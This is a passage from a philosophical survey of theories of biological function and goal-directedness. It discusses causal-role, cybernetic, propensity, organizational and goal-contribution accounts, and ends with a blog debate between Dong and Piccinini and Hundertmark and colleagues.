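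Amundson and Lauder also argue that anatomists could not rely on selected effects alone, because they can seldom establish what those effects were. Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl tested models of early insects in 1985 and found that very short wings gave no aerodynamic benefit but helped warm the body. Selection may therefore have favoured small wings for warmth and larger ones for flight, and nobody can say when the change happened. Selection on one trait also alters others. If it favours endurance in running lizards, it may incidentally increase their heart mass, body size and number of eggs, and an observer in the wild sees all of these change together.

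The wings are a weaker example than the lizards, because someone who defines function by recent selection alone doesn't need to know what the earliest wings were for. They do still need to know which trait selection has recently been acting on. Neither example shows that functions are not selected effects, since selected effects can exist even when they are hard to discover, and Amundson and Lauder themselves call their reservations mainly epistemological. But anatomists confidently publish the functions of muscles whose history of selection they do not know, and the best explanation is that they are reporting something other than selected effects.

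A further argument starts from Bock and von Wahlert's claim that every bone and muscle in the jaw usually shares the biological role of the whole jaw, which is to chew food. If selected functions follow biological roles, all these parts have the same selected function, though each does something different. A selected-effects theorist can answer that selection favoured each muscle for its own pull. That may be true of some muscles, but it doesn't follow from a history of selection for the whole jaw and would need evidence for each muscle.

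### Clouds and tumours

Critics mostly complain that the account attributes functions to too many things. In examples Cheng collects from the literature, mist would have the function of making rainbows, rocks in a river would have the function of widening the delta, and dirt stuck in a pipe would have the function of regulating water flow. In *Functions and Causal Roles* (2016), Garson separates this problem, which concerns things that have no function, from a problem about things that are dysfunctional.

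Cummins anticipated the difficulty. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own noise, the noises combine into a characteristic sound, and the heart's varying rate explains the sound's varying tempo. This account is true and has the form of a functional analysis, but Cummins argues that it has little point. An analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's, when they differ from it in type, and when the parts must be organised in a complex way to produce it. An analysis of small noises adding up to a larger noise scores low on all three. Cummins admits that this makes the appropriateness of function talk a matter of degree, which "may be philosophically disappointing, but there is no help for it".

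Amundson and Lauder use these criteria to dismiss similar examples, in which clouds would have the function of making rain, movements of the earth's plates the function of causing earthquakes, and the heart the function of adding to an animal's weight. They say scientists do not in fact analyse such systems functionally, because the systems are not organised in a complex way. They also endorse Millikan's observation that in the actual world only products of selection, or of creatures that selection produced, have interesting causal-role functions. Work in ecology makes this observation doubtful. Maclaurin and Sterelny, whom Garson quotes, discuss the functional roles of species in local communities and say that such communities do not usually have selective histories.

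Cheng proposes reading "the function" in Cummins's account as "a salient effect". This avoids the oddity of saying that the function of mist is to make rainbows, since it sounds natural to call rainbows a salient effect of mist. But it does so by giving up the contrast between functions and accidental effects, which is one of the things people wanted a theory of function to explain.

Craver thinks Cummins's criteria are symptoms of a good analysis, not what makes it good. He proposes restricting the containing systems to mechanisms, which he defines as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting to a finishing condition. To explain "organised", he borrows the philosopher William Wimsatt's test for when a whole is merely the sum of its parts. It is a mere sum if one can swap its parts around, add or remove some with only a change in amount, and take it apart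 and put it back together, and if the parts neither help nor hinder one another. The volume of a glass of gin meets all these conditions, but the circulatory system does not, because a kidney cannot replace a heart and the blood has to reach the lungs before it carries fresh oxygen to the muscles.

This restriction gives a claim about a part's role much more content. The claim that the heart pumps blood in the circulatory system now covers where the heart sits between the great veins and arteries, what shape it must have to draw blood in and push it out, and when it must do each. Experiments can check all of these. The restriction also rules out some of the counterexamples. A heart contributes to an animal's weight only by adding its own, and the droplets in a mist are interchangeable, so neither is a working part of a mechanism in these cases. Clouds are harder to exclude because the water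 cycle seems to have the organisation that Craver requires. Water has to evaporate before it can condense and condense before it can fall as rain, and a river cannot take the place of a cloud.

In *Norms of Nature* (2001), Davies limits functions to hierarchical systems, in which the organised capacities of lower-level parts explain a higher-level capacity. This remedy excludes loose collections such as mist, for much the same reason as Craver's restriction does. Davies relies on his remedy more than most, because he wants to abandon the selected-effects account altogether. He argues that the account is redundant, since one can treat a population as a system with the capacity to evolve and count a trait's selected effect as its contribution to that capacity.

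Neither remedy excludes a tumour. A malignant tumour grows its own blood supply and sheds cells that travel to other organs and settle there. The behaviour of single cells is simpler than the spread of a cancer and different in type, the steps have an order, and the explanation runs from a lower level to a higher one. So the tumour's cells have functions relative to the cancer's capacity to spread and to the patient's liability to die of it. A causal-role theorist can accept this, since cancer researchers do ask what role a gene plays in a tumour's spread, without meaning that the gene is there for the patient's good. But the example shows that diseases can be highly organised too, so organisation does not distinguish them from the healthy workings of a body.

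### Failing parts

On Cummins's definition, a part has the function of doing something only if it is able to do it, so a heart that has stopped for good no longer has the function of pumping. Cummins allows that a safety device that cannot prevent accidents may still have the function of preventing them, but only in the sense that its designers intended it to, and he sets such intentions aside for natural systems. A failing part can also gain a function that nobody would want. When the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, blood can pool and clot there, and a clot may travel to the brain. The quivering then has a function relative to an explanation of how strokes occur.

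Millikan and Neander argued that the account can't classify a ruined heart as a heart, because people define "heart" by what hearts are supposed to do. Amundson and Lauder reply that anatomists mostly classify parts by descent and structure. "Patella", for example, names a particular bone even in species where it no longer caps the knee, while "kneecap" names a part by what it does. Anatomists identify such parts by their connections, fine structure and origin in the embryo. The structure of vertebrate heart muscle is so distinctive that an anatomist could recognise a badly deformed heart under the microscope. The method doesn't extend to the hearts of molluscs, which evolved separately, and Amundson and Lauder concede that people group these with vertebrate hearts by what they do.

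The reply succeeds against the charge about classification, but it leaves the stopped heart without the function of pumping. Amundson and Lauder do not claim otherwise, since they regard purpose and dysfunction as outside the causal-role concept. Davies agrees that the account has no room for malfunction and tries to explain away the impression that it should. He says that people have learned to expect hearts to pump and call a heart defective when it doesn't. Like Franssen's suggestion, this explanation faces the objection that people also expect stones to fall.

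Neander argues that even physiologists, whose work the account is meant to fit, need a notion of normal function that it doesn't provide. As Garson reports the argument, bodies vary too much for anyone to analyse each one separately, so physiologists describe a body in which every part functions normally. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, concludes that explanations of how bodies work use this notion as well as the minimal one, and that Cummins's original definition captures neither. She makes a good case that physiology needs some standard, but it is less clear that the standard has to come from selection. For many purposes, a textbook could describe the typical heart and leave open why it is typical. However, a doctor who calls a heart defective seems to mean more than that it is unusual.

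### Dependence on the investigator's interests

In his overview, Garson describes a causal-role function as a contribution to an effect that researchers have picked out as especially interesting. Functions are not subjective on Cummins's definition, although Garson's wording can make them sound so. The definition makes functions relative to a capacity and to an analysis of it, and the analysis can be correct before anybody thinks of it. For example, the heart contributed to circulation long before Harvey described it. Once someone has specified the system and the capacity, experiments determine what each part contributes, regardless of what the experimenter hoped to find.

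The investigator's interests do determine which capacity to analyze. Alexander Rosenberg and Kenneth Schaffner suspect that this brings purposes back into the account, because Cummins analyzes only capacities that people already regard as purposive. Amundson and Lauder deny that the account depends on such capacities, and their fish jaw example supports them, since the analysis would be the same whatever the fish ate. The suspicion is more plausible as a point about ordinary speech. When people say without qualification that *the* function of the heart is to pump blood, they assume that circulation is what needs explaining, and Cummins explains this only by saying that circulation is the usual background.

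The structure of a system may also depend on the investigator's interests. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* disputes Craver's later view that functions depend on the investigator's perspective while the levels of a mechanism are real features of the world. It argues that if functions depend on perspective, the levels do too, because scientists decide what belongs to a mechanism partly by asking what its parts contribute. If that is right, Davies's restriction to hierarchical systems cannot limit functions independently of anyone's interests.

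For questions about how something works, this dependence seems to match scientific practice and not to be a defect. A physiologist and a cancer researcher can study the same blood vessel, assign it different functions and both be right, because they are explaining different things. The dependence becomes a defect when researchers use a function claim to judge that something has gone wrong. A patient whose kidneys have failed is ill whether or not anyone is studying the removal of waste, and studying how kidney failure kills doesn't mean that the failed kidneys are working properly.

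One way to avoid this is to identify the relevant capacities by the organism's own goals instead of the investigator's choice. Amundson and Lauder warn that requiring such goals to be specified in advance would seriously hinder scientific practice. Anatomists can measure what a muscle does in a jaw before anyone has settled what the jaw is for.

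## Goal-directed behaviour as a present disposition

If an organism's goals determine which of its capacities matter, something must make it true that the organism has those goals. Some philosophers and scientists have tried to explain having goals by how the whole system is now disposed to behave, regardless of its history or whether it has a mind.

### Control by error

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the idea to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the gap between how things are and some target.

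In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to define purposeful behaviour in the same way for organisms and machines, using only a system's inputs and outputs. They call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the system stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed at any final condition.

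They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, so they pick out a narrower class of behaviour, which they call teleological, that depends on negative feedback. In negative feedback, a system's current distance from its goal controls what it does next, which holds back movements that would overshoot. A machine that steers towards a moving light does this. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological in their sense, because it is over too quickly for the frog to correct it. They compare a machine that overcorrects to people with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass to their lips.

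The definition doesn't require backward causation, because the error that turns the torpedo exists before the torpedo turns. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people assumed it required backward causation.

### Plasticity and persistence

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel looked for a more general description of such systems. They settled on two features, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby explains in *Teleology* (2024). A system's behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that end.

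Nagel defined this more exactly, in terms of the states of a system's parts that affect whether it stays in a goal state, *G*. A "primary variation" is a change in one of these states that would take the system out of *G* if the others stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards *G* if, when a primary variation happens, other parts change in a way that keeps it in *G* or brings it back. Changes in the environment can also count as disturbances. Some systems can compensate for a wider range of changes than others, so directive organization comes in degrees.

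For example, suppose a thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room falls to 19°C and off when it reaches 21°C. For simplicity, assume that the room loses 1 degree every ten minutes whatever its temperature, and that the heating adds 3 degrees in the same time, for a net gain of 2. The room then takes ten minutes to warm from 19°C to 21°C and twenty minutes to cool again, so the heating runs for a third of the time.

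Now someone opens a window, and the room loses 2 degrees every ten minutes. It takes twenty minutes to warm from 19 to 21 degrees and ten to cool back to 19, so the heating runs for two-thirds of the time and still keeps the temperature in that range. This is persistence, but the heating cannot keep up if the room loses more than 3 degrees every ten minutes. The system is also plastic, because with the window shut the room will reach 21 degrees from 15 in half an hour or from 25 in forty minutes.

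A heater on a timer that ran for ten minutes in every thirty would heat a room just as well as one controlled by a thermostat while the window stayed shut. With the window open, the timer would keep the same schedule and the room would get 3 degrees colder every half hour. The two systems behave identically until something disturbs them, so whether a system has a goal depends on how it would respond to disturbances as well as on its past behaviour.

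Researchers can also test whether a system has goals by disturbing it before they know what any of its parts are for. This matters for theories that define a part's function by its contribution to a goal, because they would be of little use if people had to know the functions before they could identify the goals.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball at the bottom of a bowl passes the same tests. If a push moves it up the side in any direction, it rolls back, swings past the bottom a few times and settles there. Gravity pulls it back harder from further up, where the side is steeper. It fails to return only if a push sends it over the rim.

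Nagel admitted that almost any process that restores an equilibrium is plastic and persistent, and that a concept covering all of them would be superfluous. Physics adds to the problem, because some of its laws state that a system develops in whatever way minimises or maximises a certain quantity. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* reports his point that such principles let one state classical mechanics itself in teleological language. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so simple cases trouble them less. On their approach, one could say that the ball has a goal, but to a much lower degree than a homing missile.

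Nagel preferred to exclude the ball, so he added a condition that goes back to Sommerhoff. The variables that govern the system must be independent: within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The ball fails this condition because, once it is 5 centimetres up the side, the laws of motion determine how hard gravity pulls it back. A heating system meets it because no law of nature determines whether the heating is on when the room is at 17°C.

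But in a room with a working thermostat, the heating will be on at 17°C, so the thermostat seems to fail too. Nagel answered a criticism of this kind with the example of the Watt governor, whose arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. If someone unhooks the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. When it is connected, the two depend on each other because of how the system is put together, not because of the laws of nature alone.

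Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), tries six versions of the condition and argues that all fail. If the condition requires only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because the local temperature changes the pendulum's length independently of gravity. If it requires two independent forces that restore the equilibrium, a steel pendulum swinging above a magnet meets it. If those forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water, which really is goal-directed. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, but each responds only to the blood, not to the other. In response to the Watt governor, Bedau points out that a bowl holding a marble can also be dismantled. If someone smashes the bowl, nothing returns the marble to its place, so this balance of forces also depended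 on how the system was put together.

The argument about the smashed bowl is weaker than the others. A governor disconnected from its engine still has arms, and their spread can vary independently of the engine. Smashing the bowl only removes what pushed the marble back, without freeing one part to vary independently of another. Nagel's example seems to require a separate part whose state follows the disturbance only because of how it is connected. That is close to requiring negative feedback, and Tugby suggests that feedback may be the mechanism that satisfies Nagel's condition. A feedback requirement excludes the marble. It also excludes Bedau's pendulums, including an elaborate one whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, because none of them has a part that responds to how far the bob has moved from its resting position.

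Bedau thinks that no amount of added machinery could make a pendulum goal-directed, because it would still lack value. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using an organ with a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls just as it would in any other bowl, but it is part of a goal-directed system because its behaviour is good for the creature. This account requires some things to have interests of their own, and Bedau thinks that a plant does but a whirlpool in a draining bath does not. Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in 1950 that a weapon could end up pursuing targets its designers never intended. This raises a difficulty for Bedau, since such a weapon might benefit nobody. He could say that it only behaves as if it had a goal, but it would still follow its targets when they moved, and anyone trying to escape it would have to plan for that.

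### Goals that are missing or never reached

A homing missile that follows a decoy never reaches its target, and scientists may search for an element that doesn't exist, yet both still seem to have goals. There cannot be several routes to a target that doesn't exist, and such a target cannot send out signals. Tugby traces this objection to Richard Taylor, a critic of the 1943 paper.

The problem about signals arises partly from the wording of the 1943 paper, which uses the phrase "signals from the goal". A thermostat gets its signals from the air in the room and compares them with a setting, and it works the same way whether or not the room ever reaches 20°C. Frederick Adams generalised this point, arguing that a feedback system responds to an internal representation of its target, which in a thermostat can be the position of the dial. Critics object that a thermostat has no mind and cannot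 literally represent anything. Adams's reply also risks circularity for philosophers who explain representation in terms of function, since they cannot also say that functions depend on goals and goals on representations.

When a system fails, several different goals may fit what it did. Tugby imagines his baby son crying at night without waking either parent. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and nothing that happened afterwards settles which. Likewise, if the night is so cold that the room never gets above 15°C, the thermostat keeps the heating on, as it would if someone had set the dial to 25.

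The usual reply is to look at what the system would have done in other conditions. If the cold had eased, the heating would have gone off at 21 with one setting and at 26 with the other. In Israel Scheffler's example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, and we can say its goal is to get out because it would leave if the door opened. Lowell Nissen thinks such conditionals can give the wrong answer. Suppose there is a deep freeze outside. If the door opened, the dog would feel the cold and decide to stay, even though its goal had been to get out. Adding "provided that its goal did not change" would make the analysis circular. Adding "in ideal conditions" might also make it circular, though less obviously, because ideal conditions seem to be those in which nothing changes or frustrates the goal.

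Tugby asks a deeper question about what makes the conditionals true. If the dog would leave because it wants to get out, its goal explains its dispositions, but the theory was supposed to explain the goal by the dispositions. This problem is harder for the dog than for the thermostat. The dial, switch and wiring make it true that the heating would go off at 21, and an electrician can describe them without mentioning goals. Nobody can yet describe what underlies a dog's dispositions in this way, but a reductionist needs only that such a description exists.

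Error is a more serious problem. If someone holds a candle near the thermostat's sensor, the heating stays off while the room cools to 12°C. The thermostat's present disposition leaves it unclear whether it is failing to keep the room warm or responding correctly to a hot sensor. Selection history left the same doubt about whether the frog's tongue was for catching flies or small dark things.

Bedau makes the related point that a faulty system may be plastic and persistent towards the wrong state. A thermostat with a bent part might hold the room at 26°C when its dial is set to 20°C. If its goal is whatever temperature it now keeps steady, then its goal is 26°C and it is working correctly. Calling it faulty requires an appeal to the dial, the maker's intentions or the history of such devices, and only the dial is a present feature of the system.

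Anyone who defines goals by present dispositions must accept that Swampman has goals as soon as he appears. Patrick Butlin instead gives a historical account of goals.

### Tugby's account

Tugby argues that a general theory of function must refer to goals, because selected-effects accounts allow too few functions and causal-role accounts too many. Adams illustrates the excess with the moon, which moves the tides but does not have the function of doing so. If a function must contribute to a goal of the system, a new trait can have a function without any ancestry, while the moon has no function because moving the tides serves no goal. On this view, whether functions are objective depends on whether goals are.

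Tugby doubts that anyone can define goals in non-teleological terms, and he bases them on powers instead. A power is a real, present property directed by its nature at some outcome, as solubility is directed at dissolving. He draws on Kroll's analysis, in which an activated power either produces its outcome immediately or starts a process that would produce it if uninterrupted. Every power has an end in this sense, even an electron's charge, but Tugby reserves "goal" for the ends of plastic and persistent powers, which belong to complex systems. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, also starts from Braithwaite's idea of plasticity and arrives at a kind of teleology that he expects most physicalists to reject.

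On Tugby's account, a system's goal is whatever its characteristic powers are directed at, so a system can have a goal it never achieves. Salt that never gets wet is still soluble, and a homing missile that missed still had the power to hit its target. These powers explain what the system would have done in other conditions. To explain how a power can be directed at something that never happens, Tugby appeals to Platonic types. Solubility is directed at dissolving in general, an abstract type that exists even if nothing ever dissolves. He thinks this may also cover physically impossible goals, such as travelling faster than light, though it may not cover logically impossible ones, such as proving a false mathematical conjecture.

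Some philosophers object that directedness, taken as basic, is no easier to understand than the dispositions it is supposed to explain. It guarantees that there is a fact about why the baby was crying, but it provides no new way to find out. It also does not settle whether the thermostat's power is directed at a warm room or a warm sensor. The evidence is still how the system responds to disturbance, as it was for Nagel. Tugby also allows that a system's powers may depend on those of its parts, and a reductionist will ask what directedness adds to a description of the switch and the wiring.

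Tugby is inclined to accept that a system can have a goal even if it is only slightly plastic and persistent. If the ball in the bowl counts as such a system, the side of the bowl has the function of sending the ball back. Requiring functions to serve goals would then exclude much less than he hopes.

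## Functions as contributions to fitness, goals or self-maintenance

Selected-effects accounts can explain why a stopped heart has failed at something only by referring to its ancestors. Causal-role accounts don't need the ancestors, but they provide no standard by which the heart has failed. Some philosophers have tried to base a standard on the living animal's own chances of survival, on what it must do to keep existing, or on its goals.

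### A propensity to survive

Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, model function on fitness. Fitness is usually understood as a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break, and lightning can kill a very fit animal. Since an animal is fit before it survives, its fitness can help explain why it survives. Some critics instead took the fittest to be whichever creatures survived, and so thought Darwin's "survival of the fittest" was empty. Bigelow and Pargetter think selected-effects theorists make the same mistake about function. If a trait gets its function from having helped its bearers survive, that function cannot explain why the trait persisted.

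On their definition, a trait has a function just when it gives its owner a propensity that improves the owner's chances of survival in its natural habitat. A bee's sting therefore has a function even though most bees never use theirs. They reach this definition by asking what a history of selection normally involves. For sweating to have been selected, it must have cooled many animals when they were hot. A long series of flukes could have had the same result, but that is very unlikely, so the history normally reflects a standing propensity. They conclude that this propensity is what makes sweating functional, and that it did so from the start.

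A useful new trait therefore has a function as soon as it appears. It may die out through bad luck, but if it spreads, its function may be the reason. A trait that no longer helps has no function, even if it helped in the past. If the world had come into existence five minutes ago, exactly as it is now, hearts would still have the function of pumping blood.

The standard is survival in the natural habitat, which for an organ includes the rest of the body. If other organs fail, a sound heart may no longer improve the animal's chances, but it is still performing its function because it would improve them in a healthy body. The account has more trouble with an organ that has itself failed. A ruined heart gives its owner no propensity to survive, so considered on its own it has no function. One can assign the function to hearts in general instead, but then one needs a way to determine which hearts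 set the standard. Bigelow and Pargetter describe an organ's natural habitat as a "functioning, healthy" system of the type usual for the species. That description relies on a distinction between health and malfunction that the account was supposed to explain.

The main objection is that the account allows too many functions. Doctors use heart sounds to diagnose illness, so the sounds now improve people's chances of survival. Bigelow and Pargetter admit that it sounds wrong to call alerting doctors a function of the sounds. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, report Peter McLaughlin's more general version of the objection. For any effect of a trait, one can imagine a situation in the animal's habitat in which that effect would help it survive. If even a slight propensity to aid survival is enough for a function, every trait has indefinitely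 many functions. Requiring a larger increase in the chance of survival would reduce the number, but it might not rule out alerting doctors, because doctors use heart sounds all the time.

Bigelow and Pargetter's better reply is that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping. Hearts would make it whether or not doctors listened, so the sound helps the patient survive but does nothing to preserve heart sounds. This is a good reason to exclude the sound, but it changes the account by requiring a function to help preserve the trait as well as the animal. That is close to Wright's idea that a thing is there because of what it does. Mitchell (1995), in *Function, fitness and disposition*, argues that the propensity account does not address the explanatory question for which philosophers developed etiological theories. Capraru notes that Bigelow and Pargetter accept that hearts often exist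 because earlier hearts performed their function. They deny only that any particular heart exists because of the function it has.

### Keeping the system going

Proponents of the organizational account try to show that a particular heart does exist partly because of what it does. Mossio and colleagues start with simpler things, such as a candle flame. The flame's heat vaporises wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and the burning sustains the flame. They call this kind of circular dependence "organizational closure". Because of this closure, they think, the flame keeps burning partly through its own effects, and it is "supposed" to do whatever it must to avoid going out.

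The parts of a flame nevertheless have no functions, because its molecules all contribute to a single pattern and nobody can distinguish their contributions. Functions also require "organizational differentiation", which means that the system itself makes distinct structures that help maintain it in different ways. In a living cell, for example, the membrane keeps substances at the right concentrations, while DNA serves as a template for replacing proteins as they decay. Mossio and colleagues also imagine identical molecules that only catalyse the production of more copies of themselves. None of them has a function, but if some began to produce a membrane that kept raw materials close by, both the catalysts and the membrane would have functions.

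On their definition, a type of trait *T* has a function in a self-maintaining system *S*, whose organization is *O*, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **C1:** *T* contributes to the maintenance of *O*.
- **C2:** *O* exerts constraints that help produce and maintain *T*.
- **C3:** *S* is organizationally differentiated.

The heart meets C1 because circulating blood carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them. It meets C2 because the body grows the heart and keeps it alive, and C3 because the body also makes many other organs that contribute in other ways. Oxygen fails C2 because the body doesn't make it, so it is useful but has no function. Mossio and colleagues use C3 to exclude the water cycle, which was hard to exclude on Craver's account. But clouds and rivers seem to be distinct structures with different effects, so excluding the water cycle needs more argument.

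An enzyme that arises by mutation has a function as soon as it helps feed the organism that makes it. As on the propensity account, a trait that has stopped doing what it was selected for no longer has a function, though it once did.

The standard for a part is what the system needs to maintain itself, and systems of one class can maintain themselves in more than one way. Mossio and colleagues call each way a "regime of self-maintenance". Every human regime needs a heart that pumps, but not every regime needs sight, because blind people find other ways to get food and move around. A function requires C1, C2 and C3, and a malfunctioning trait fails C1. It still counts as having a function because the definition applies to types of trait. Hearts as a type contribute to the maintenance of human bodies, so a heart that doesn't contribute has failed.

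The standard for a damaged organ therefore comes partly from other members of the class, not only from its own body. This causes difficulty when someone goes blind and shifts to a regime that doesn't need eyes. The eyes have failed by the standard of sighted people's regime, but nothing is wrong with them by the standard of the new one. An eye doctor would use the sighted standard, but the patient's present organization doesn't explain why that is the right one.

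Mossio and colleagues also use regimes to rank functions. The heart's primary function is to pump, because even the most basic regime depends on pumping. Secondary functions may include making a sound, for the heart where there are doctors, and holding up glasses, for the nose where there are opticians. On this account, some supposed accidents are functions of a lower rank. Mossio and colleagues expect primary functions to coincide with selected effects in many cases, because simpler regimes are presumably older, but they don't think selection makes them functions.

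### Whether history comes back in

Reproduction causes the most trouble for this account. Sperm does nothing to keep the male alive, so it fails C1 if the system is the individual animal. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, add the case of greylag geese, which call to stop their young from trying to fly too early. The calls help the goslings but not the parents that make them.

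In 2009 Mossio and colleagues suggested that organisms belong to larger self-maintaining systems, in which reproductive traits have functions. They admitted that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. In 2011 they proposed that a parent and its offspring together form an "encompassing system", which maintains itself for longer than either of them lives.

Artiga and Martínez argue that this solution turns the account into an etiological one. In their example, a donkey's semen that hasn't yet fertilised anything hasn't helped maintain whatever made it. The semen of earlier donkeys did help, because it continued the lineage that produced this donkey and its semen. So this donkey's semen has its function because semen helped the donkey's ancestors reproduce, which is an etiological explanation.

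Mossio and Saborido, in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that this misunderstands closure. They hold that closure describes a network of mutual dependencies, considered apart from time, and that the relevant system is not the lineage. We can say that donkeys depend on semen and semen on donkeys without saying which donkey produced which.

This reply removes the ancestors from the definition but makes it harder to explain why a trait exists. A timeless description of mutual dependence leaves out what caused this donkey's semen to exist, and a description that includes the cause has to include earlier donkeys. The account can avoid history or explain why reproductive traits exist, but it is hard to see how it could do both. Even the heart has a short history, since it is alive now partly because it was pumping a minute ago. Mossio and colleagues accept this, as Artiga and Martínez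 point out.

But a history need not involve selection. A lineage could maintain itself without ever having had a rival, and Artiga and Martínez define "etiological" broadly enough to allow for this. So even if they are right, the organizational account doesn't have to become a selected-effects account. The mutant's enzyme would have its function after one useful meal rather than after several generations, and Swampman's heart would have its function once the blood it pumped had kept his body alive for a moment.

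Capraru raises a further problem about parasites. *Toxoplasma gondii* changes the behaviour of the mouse it lives in. Suppose it does so because the change helps the parasite spread. The change doesn't help the mouse, or the combined system of mouse and parasite, to survive, so the account seems to give it no function. A defender could again appeal to an encompassing system, this time of parasites and their offspring, but would also have to explain how the mouse's behaviour can belong to the parasites' system.

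### Contributions to goals

The goal-contribution account handles reproduction more simply, by counting it as a goal. In Boorse's 1976 version, a heart's function is the contribution that hearts normally make to the organism's goals, chiefly survival and reproduction. "Normally" is statistical, so a heart that does much less than most hearts do is malfunctioning. Bigelow and Pargetter regard this statistical standard as the main difference between Boorse's account and theirs. For them, what usually happens is only evidence of a propensity.

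Boorse relied on goal-directed behaviour, so he had to explain why the ball in the bowl doesn't count as goal-directed. Gualtiero Piccinini and his co-authors have removed goal-directed behaviour from the definition. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini instead list four goals that populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A function is a regular contribution by a type of trait to one of these goals. The goose's call clearly counts as helping others. Dong and Piccinini consider the organizational account mostly compatible with theirs, because they equate self-maintenance with survival and development.

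The word "regular" excludes lucky accidents, such as Russell being saved by his smoking. A trait malfunctions if it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Digestion slows during hard exercise because blood is diverted to the muscles, but this is not a malfunction, since the muscles need it more. Dong and Piccinini also welcome Brandon Conley's proposal that a part malfunctions if it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. On this proposal, a failing heart still has the function of pumping because other hearts pump.

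### The exchange on the Brains Blog

That article opened a four-post exchange on the Brains Blog. In the article, Dong and Piccinini argued that selected-effects accounts wrongly deny functions to new mutations, such as one that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar, and to newly invented gadgets.

Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)*, replied that new traits usually develop from older ones by small steps and inherit their functions. When a light-sensitive patch first folded inwards, it could detect the direction of light as well as its presence. The new ability was only a beneficial side effect until selection favoured it, when it became a function. If a wholly new ability appeared by chance, they think there would be nothing it was *supposed* to do. They think artefacts may need a separate theory, or may get their functions from the choices of designers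 and users. Their position is consistent, but they accept the conclusion that Dong and Piccinini find implausible, that brand-new traits have no functions, and deny only that it is a problem.

In the third post, *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi argued against the goal-contribution account. They first asked how the first instance of a new trait could have a function if functions require regular contributions, since it hasn't yet done anything regularly. They then took up a problem Neander raised in 1983. If pneumonia spread until most lungs no longer supplied enough oxygen, lungs would no longer regularly contribute to survival. On the goal-contribution account, they would lose their function and so would no longer be malfunctioning. Healthy eyes could also lose their function if a disease elsewhere in the body, or a drastic change in the environment, meant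 that seeing no longer helped anyone survive.

Hundertmark and colleagues also asked how regular a contribution has to be to count as a function. At most one sperm in 300 million fertilises an egg, yet fertilisation is the function of sperm. Heart sounds help with diagnosis far more often, yet most people deny that this is their function. Hundertmark and colleagues concluded that such cases have to be decided by past selection. Sperm fertilised eggs often enough for selection to favour them. Rita Marley's dreadlocks may once have saved her life by slowing a bullet, but selection never favoured hair for doing so.

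Dong and Piccinini replied in *Rethinking Functions* (13 December 2024), using a formulation that Piccinini had published with Garson in 2014, on which functions are the contributions that traits regularly make *when they do contribute*. A given sperm is very unlikely to fertilise an egg, but if it has contributed to reproduction, it very probably did so by fertilising one. Similarly, if lungs were to contribute to survival during the pandemic, they would do so by supplying oxygen, so that remains their function.

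This deals well with the sperm, but its verdict on heart sounds seems to depend on what counts as the trait. When a heart contributes to survival, it nearly always does so by pumping, so making sounds is not its function. But if the trait is the sound itself, it contributes only by giving somebody information, so that would be its function.

Dong and Piccinini also suggest that a contribution is regular enough if natural selection could act on it. They stress that this reverses the selected-effects account. On their view, selection can favour an effect because it is a function, not the other way round. Bigelow and Pargetter had similarly suggested that a function is a propensity for selection. In a comment below the post, Hundertmark replied that selection is then inescapable after all. That is true in a sense, but the new criterion requires only that selection *could* favour an effect, not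 that it has done so.

His other comment is more damaging. He asked whether any trait of the relevant type actually has to perform the function. If none has to, a womb would have the function of releasing eggs, since that would contribute to reproduction if wombs could do it. If some must, a disease that stopped all of them would still remove the function, which is the pandemic problem again. Counting what traits of that type did before the disease would avoid this, but the theory would then depend on past performance again, though not necessarily on past selection. Hundertmark and colleagues had said that regular contributions in the past would solve the problem, and they appealed to selection only to settle how regular the contributions must be.

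Dong and Piccinini also cited bacteria that acquire genes from other bacteria as evidence that functions don't require a history of selection. A gene for antibiotic resistance helps the bacterium that receives it immediately. Hundertmark replied that the gene may already have undergone selection in the bacteria that carried it before, so the example doesn't decide between the theories. A newly mutated gene would be a better test, but the two sides had already disagreed about that case.

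Hundertmark and colleagues end their second post with a compromise. A trait's "blueprint function" is the contribution it would make to the system's capacities if the system were fully functional and in its natural environment. Past selection determines what counts as fully functional and which environment is natural, but the trait itself need not have been selected for. A muscle in a fish's jaw could therefore have a function even if selection acted only on the jaw as a whole. The proposal would explain why biologists seldom investigate a trait's evolutionary past before attributing a function to it.

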